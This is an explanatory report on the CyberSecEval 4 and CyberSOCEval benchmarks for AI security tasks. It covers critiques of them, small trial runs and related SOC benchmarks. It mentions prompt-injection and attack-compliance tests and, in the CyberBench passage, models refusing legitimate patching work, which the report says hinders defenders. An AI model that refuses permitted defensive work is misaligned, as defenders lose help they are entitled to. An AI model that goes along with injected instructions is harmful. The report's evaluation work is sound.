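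The comparison was loose because o3 and DeepSeek-R1 differ from the other models in more than their use of reasoning. The researchers also left each model's "thinking level" at the provider's default. A cleaner experiment would vary the amount of reasoning within one model. Microsoft (2025) did this on its own benchmark of simulated investigations, where lower reasoning settings cut GPT-5's performance by nearly 19%. On 478 of CyberSOCEval's malware questions, *CT0* (2026) reports that a thinking step raised a security model's exact-match accuracy from 20.7% to 25.7%. Reasoning can evidently help with security work. Microsoft's result is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis because GPT-5 is a general-purpose model, but reasoning may help more with planning a long investigation than with answering a question about a document.

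Strict scoring is another possible explanation, though it is weaker than it first appears. A model that judges each of nine options correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, would get all nine right on only 23% of questions. If reasoning raised its accuracy on each option to 90%, its exact-match score would rise to 39%. In this case, strict scoring lowers both scores but makes the improvement look larger. It would hide an improvement if most questions had one or two doubtful options that even a careful model got wrong.

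Such options could result from mistakes in the answer key. With exact-match scoring, one mistake in the key can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. Experts reviewed every question until the set met the team's quality target, which the paper doesn't specify. An audit of eight other cybersecurity benchmarks, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the risk is real. An automated checker with access to web searches examined 998 questions on which most models disagreed with the official answer, and found the official answer wrong in 238 of them (24%). The error rate across all the questions could be much lower, since the checker examined only disputed ones.

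The software that runs a test can also put reasoning models at a disadvantage. Berriche and colleagues found that, on one benchmark, the software stopped each response at the first line break, while Qwen3.6 was still reasoning and had not given an answer. Correcting the settings raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. The CyberSOCEval team tried to limit such problems by adjusting the instructions for models whose answers the software often failed to read. Even so, the two ends of the range of malware scores moved by eight and six points between the original and revised figures, enough to hide or create a modest advantage for reasoning models.

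### What multiple choice leaves out

SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* raises the more basic objection that a good score doesn't show that a model would be useful in a SOC. SentinelLABS is the research arm of SentinelOne, a competitor of CrowdStrike, but it also criticises other organisations' benchmarks and praises CyberSOCEval's confidence intervals and random baselines.

SentinelLABS's main objection is that CyberSOCEval leaves out the hardest part of a real investigation, which is choosing what to ask, which data to collect and what to ignore. Each question comes with the relevant document and a list of possible answers. The model can't compare several alerts, look for another log or pass the case to a colleague. It also isn't penalised for guessing, whereas in a SOC "I don't know, let me check" may be the best answer. SentinelLABS would prefer tests linked to results such as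 how quickly a team detects and contains an attack.

The researchers acknowledge much of this. They chose multiple-choice questions because the results are easy to repeat and interpret, and accepted that the format would be less realistic. Questions have many options and can have several correct answers, so lucky guesses are rare. The researchers also warn against using a score to predict accuracy in a particular organisation, whose data and likely attackers may differ from those in the test. They think the benchmark indicates which of two systems reasons better, but that organisations will still want private tests based on their own data.

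This addresses the concern about guessing, but not the objection about choosing what to investigate. Even a relative comparison is useful to a SOC only if the models that do best on the questions also tend to do best at the work. The researchers wanted high performance on the test to "translate to real-world efficiency gains", but they did not compare scores with the performance of analysts using the same models. Until someone does, the results are better evidence of how well models interpret security documents than of how much time the models would save a SOC.

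SentinelLABS also objects to the use of language models to write or grade security tests, especially when they come from a company whose own models are under test. In CyberSOCEval, ordinary software marks the answers, so the objection applies only to how the questions were written. The researchers drafted them using only Llama models, to comply with other companies' terms of use, and they admit that this could favour Meta's models. A Llama model might do better on questions written by a related model. Expert editing should reduce this bias, but the researchers don't claim that it removes it. They could measure it by drafting a second set of questions with another company's model and checking whether the rankings change.

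CyberSOCEval does not test incident response, although CrowdStrike listed it among the workflows the benchmark tests in its September 2025 press release. CrowdStrike also said organisations could use the benchmark to "validate performance under pressure and prove operational readiness". The *CyberSOCEval* paper leaves incident response to future work, partly because experts may disagree about which threat a given organisation should deal with first, and partly because it is hard to give a model realistic details of a business.

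CrowdStrike has since written more cautiously about public benchmarks. Its *Benchmaxxing* (August 2026) says most cybersecurity benchmarks don't test whether an AI agent can reason through a whole attack and devise new ways to detect or stop it. The company prefers private tests that it updates regularly, partly because developers can tune their models to public ones. It still cites CyberSOCEval as a public benchmark that advances the industry's shared understanding.

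## Who has used CyberSecEval 4, and with what results (October 2025 to December 2026)

Researchers can run much of CyberSecEval 4 without Meta's test software. In April 2026, Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's open collection of AI tests, added a version with eight of the suite's tasks. This version uses fixed copies of Meta's and CrowdStrike's data, so later changes to either won't alter the questions.

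The project built prototypes of two more tasks but left them out because they weren't realistic enough. The patching prototype didn't give the model the program's source code and couldn't build the program to confirm that a patch worked. Because this task was left out, Inspect Evals offers only one of the two defensive benchmarks, CyberSOCEval. The other prototype, "autonomous uplift", was meant to test attacks on a computer, but it returned made-up results for the model's commands instead of running them on a real target. The eight tasks also don't cover code interpreter abuse, vulnerability exploitation or prompt injection in images, all of which are in Meta's version.

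### A trial with 183 questions

On 11 April 2026, the project tried out the eight tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5 mini, and on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. To save money, it gave each model the same 183 of the 7,883 test items, or about 2%.

| Task | Full set | Used in trial | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with attack requests | 1,000 | 23 | 1 to 8 responses judged malicious |
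| False refusals | 750 | 17 | 0 or 1 harmless requests refused |
| Insecure code (instruct) | 1,916 | 45 | 33% to 49% of responses flagged |
| Insecure code (autocomplete) | 1,916 | 45 | 33% to 44% of responses flagged |
| Multilingual prompt injection | 1,004 | 23 | "Accuracy" of 9% to 22% |
| Phishing conversations | 100 | 3 | 0 or 1 successful |
| Malware analysis | 609 | 14 | 3 or 4 correct |
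| Threat intelligence | 588 | 13 | 6 to 9 correct |

Inspect Evals presents the trial mainly as a check that its software works, and the samples are too small to show much else. Four of the five models answered 3 of the 14 malware questions correctly, or 21%. The standard error is about 11 percentage points, so a rough 95% range runs from 0% to 44%. All the malware scores from 2025, which run from 15% to 34%, fall within that range.

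A result of 3 out of 14 is compatible with a large improvement since 2025, no change or a decline. A model that could answer 40% of the full set, well above the best score from 2025, would still get three or fewer right on a random sample of 14 questions about 12% of the time. A model that could answer only 15% would get at least three right about 35% of the time. With all 609 questions, the standard error would fall below two percentage points.

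The threat intelligence results also come from few questions. GPT-5 mini did best with 69% and GPT-5.1 worst with 46%, a difference of only three questions. The prompt injection results are given as "accuracy", with no explanation in the documentation of whether a high score means that the attack worked or that the model resisted it.

The newer models show no clear improvement on the insecure-code tests, which had the largest samples. The detector flagged between a third and a half of their responses, compared with an average of 30% for the seven models in Meta's 2023 study. Even with 45 tests, the standard error is about seven percentage points, and the detector bundled with Inspect Evals may not flag exactly the same code as Meta's did in 2023.

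These results also show why a pass rate is hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most code flagged on both tests, and its code most resembled the original human-written code. GPT-5 mini's code resembled the original least, and no model had less code flagged. This pattern could be chance, but each test is built around a mistake in the original code, so a model that writes similar code is more likely to repeat that mistake.

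A full run would not be expensive for an AI company. From a trial with five items per task, the project estimated the cost of running all eight tasks once:

| Model | Estimated cost of a full run |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $29 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $64 |
| GPT-5.1 | $115 |
| GPT-5.4 | $193 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $213 |

All five models together would cost about $614. AutoPatchBench, which needs terabytes of storage, is harder for a small group to run.

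### Use in research on specialised models

IBM researchers used CyberSOCEval to test CyberPal 2.0, a family of small models trained for security work. Small models can run on an organisation's own computers, which is useful for the many organisations that can't send confidential security data to an outside company. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, first released in October 2025, reports results only for the threat intelligence part. The researchers had trained their models on texts of up to 8,000 tokens, and even the shortened malware logs are about 32,000 tokens long.

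The table compares three CyberPal models with general-purpose Qwen3 models of the same size and starting point. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

| Size | Qwen3, exact match | CyberPal 2.0, exact match | Qwen3, Jaccard | CyberPal 2.0, Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 6.0% | 19.4% | 10.1% | 51.9% |
| 8 billion | 42.9% | 38.6% | 58.6% | 65.6% |
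| 14 billion | 43.5% | 45.1% | 63.1% | 67.8% |

The consistent and substantial improvement that the paper describes appears only in the Jaccard score, which gives partial credit. By exact match, the 8-billion-parameter model did worse than its Qwen3 counterpart, and the 14-billion-parameter model's gain is small enough to be chance. The researchers also reran GPT-4o and two Llama 4 models with the same instructions, and these scored 50% to 54%. The paper puts the remaining gap at roughly 4%, which also fits the Jaccard scores, but by exact match the 14-billion-parameter model was five to nine points behind. The results table leaves out CyberPal's largest model, which has 20 billion parameters.

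The same researchers ran the older insecure-code tests, where all four CyberPal models had lower pass rates than the models they were compared with, by 6.5 percentage points on average. The researchers point out that the comparison models had received extra training to make their responses safer, whereas most of the CyberPal models started from versions without it. Even so, better scores on security questions can come with less secure code, which matters to a company choosing a model for its SOC. Testing both risk and defence in one suite makes this easier to notice.

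A year later, *CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter security model from the company Alias Robotics on 478 of the 609 malware questions, and set aside the other 131 for development. The model scored between 4% and 26%, depending on how it produced its answers. Its specialised training made almost no difference on this test. In the standard setting it scored 20.7%, and the general-purpose Qwen model it was built from scored 20.3%.

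The answer format mattered far more. When the model could write a short answer freely, the software could read only 248 of its 478 answers, and the model scored 9.8%. When the software forced it to return a list of option letters, every answer was readable and the score rose to 20.7%. When the model could think first, with a limit of 1,536 tokens, only 51 answers were readable and it scored 4.2%. A second request for the final answer raised that score to 25.7%. Two groups could therefore test the same model on the same questions and report very different scores.

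Mayoral-Vilches also removed half the fields from the shortened malware logs before giving them to the model. The score barely changed, at 20.1% or 20.9% depending on how the fields were chosen. This fits the original researchers' finding about shortened logs and has the same weakness, since the questions came from filtered logs.

### Scores for the leading models

Mayoral-Vilches also tested two larger Alias models on the malware questions. With the same limit on answer length, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 28.2% and the 800-billion-parameter model 30.3%. Both are close to the better scores from 2025, although the largest model used only a low level of reasoning. The paper compares the Alias models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Mistral Large 4 only on a different benchmark, so it doesn't show how a leading general-purpose model of 2026 would do on CyberSOCEval.

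That other benchmark is Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which a model must find a hidden piece of text. AI developers publish Cybench scores in their model cards, the documents that describe a new model and its test results. Mayoral-Vilches cautions that those scores come from tests that allow the model several attempts at each challenge, so they aren't comparable with results from a single attempt. Like the older half of CyberSecEval, Cybench measures offensive skill.

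Meta says in its documentation that it has run the suite on Llama 4 and on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but the documentation's introduction gives no scores. Microsoft has reported a result for its MAI-Thinking-1 model. The benchmark-results site LLM Stats lists that result as 0.630 on its *CyberSecEval 4* page (2026), which included no other model in June 2026.

This number is hard to interpret. A high score is good on threat intelligence but bad on compliance with attack requests, and according to Inspect Evals, an average across the tasks would be meaningless. The number may be a result from a single test, such as the pass rate for insecure code. LLM Stats links to the version 3 paper as its source, but version 3 contains neither of the defensive benchmarks.

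Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a newer benchmark that includes patching, covers many of the models released in 2026. It uses crashes from ARVO, the dataset behind AutoPatchBench, but selects more recent bugs. In 56 of its tasks, an agent receives the source code, the crash input and the crash report, and must repair the program. The patched program has to build, run on the original crash input without crashing, and behave like the developers' fixed version on hidden inputs. In another 60 tasks, the agent must find an input that crashes a program, without being told where the bug is.

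In November 2026, the highest overall scores were 80.4% for a model called Wonder, 78.0% for GPT-6 Sol and 77.9% for Gemini 4 Argon. These scores combine finding bugs with repairing them, so they can't be compared with the 5% to 11% that Meta's patch generator achieved on AutoPatchBench-Lite. Vals AI also counts a refusal as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4% in its ordinary form and 74.6% in a form labelled "CVP". Refusals may explain much of that gap, and if they do, the ordinary model's safeguards also hinder defenders. CyberSecEval's false refusal test measures the same problem, but with written questions instead of a real repair job.

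### From answering questions to investigating

Critics at SentinelLABS had objected that CyberSOCEval gives a model the relevant document instead of making it decide where to look. Results for the three Alias models suggest that this difference matters. Mayoral-Vilches also tested these models on an adapted version of Microsoft's benchmark of simulated investigations, where a model can make up to six database queries before answering. In the harder setting, the database contained logs but no security alerts.

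| Alias model | CyberSOCEval malware questions | Investigation with alerts | Investigation without alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 21.1% | 31.0% | 11.9% |
| 30 billion parameters | 28.2% | 57.1% | 16.7% |
| 800 billion parameters | 30.3% | 72.6% | 39.3% |

The models finish in the same order on all three tests, which is mildly encouraging for CyberSOCEval. But the two larger models score almost the same on the malware questions, while the 800-billion model is clearly better at investigating without alerts. The size of that gap is uncertain, because there were only 84 investigation questions, drawn from seven incidents, and the largest model had more room to reason.

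Two benchmarks from October 2026 cite CyberSOCEval and test more than question answering. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) presents ALERT-BENCH, which gives an agent a single alert. The agent must search a live store of the organisation's logs and decide whether to dismiss the alert or pass it to an analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 come from an attack. Agents organised in five common ways missed 40% to 70% of the attack alerts. They often treated an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong, and four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts when their searches found nothing. Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent challenges another's decision and a third judges between them. It missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts, but passed more alerts to analysts. CyberSOCEval can't detect whether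 a model misreads an empty search result, because the document it gives the model always contains the evidence.

*SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 216 sets of linked records from computers, applications and network traffic, and checked their reasoning as well as their answers. The models had to decide whether an attack was being prepared, was under way or had produced a result, and cite the records that supported each claim. They could also answer that the evidence was insufficient, an option that SentinelLABS had found missing from CyberSOCEval. The four answers were equally common, so guessing would score about 25%. The best model scored 44%, and Wang and colleagues found that some correct answers rested on faulty reasoning.

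### Maintenance

A copy of Meta's documentation from May 2026 still describes version 4 as the latest, and a web search in December 2026 found no announcement of a version 5. The documentation's introduction calls AutoPatchBench the new benchmark but does not list CyberSOCEval among the tests, although CrowdStrike had announced the release of CyberSOCEval eight months earlier. This suggests Meta has not kept the page fully up to date, though its engineers may still be maintaining the code.

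Two outside users, Inspect Evals and Mayoral-Vilches, work from fixed copies of the data, so they depend less on Meta's updates. Inspect Evals also maintains its own software. In late April 2026, it fixed an error that had recorded some of the judge model's responses as zero because the software couldn't read their format. The error affected the phishing task and both unreleased prototypes. Other developers reuse parts of the suite. Promptfoo's *CyberSecEval Dataset for LLM Security Testing* describes a plugin that downloads Meta's multilingual prompt injection tests so that companies can try them on their own applications.
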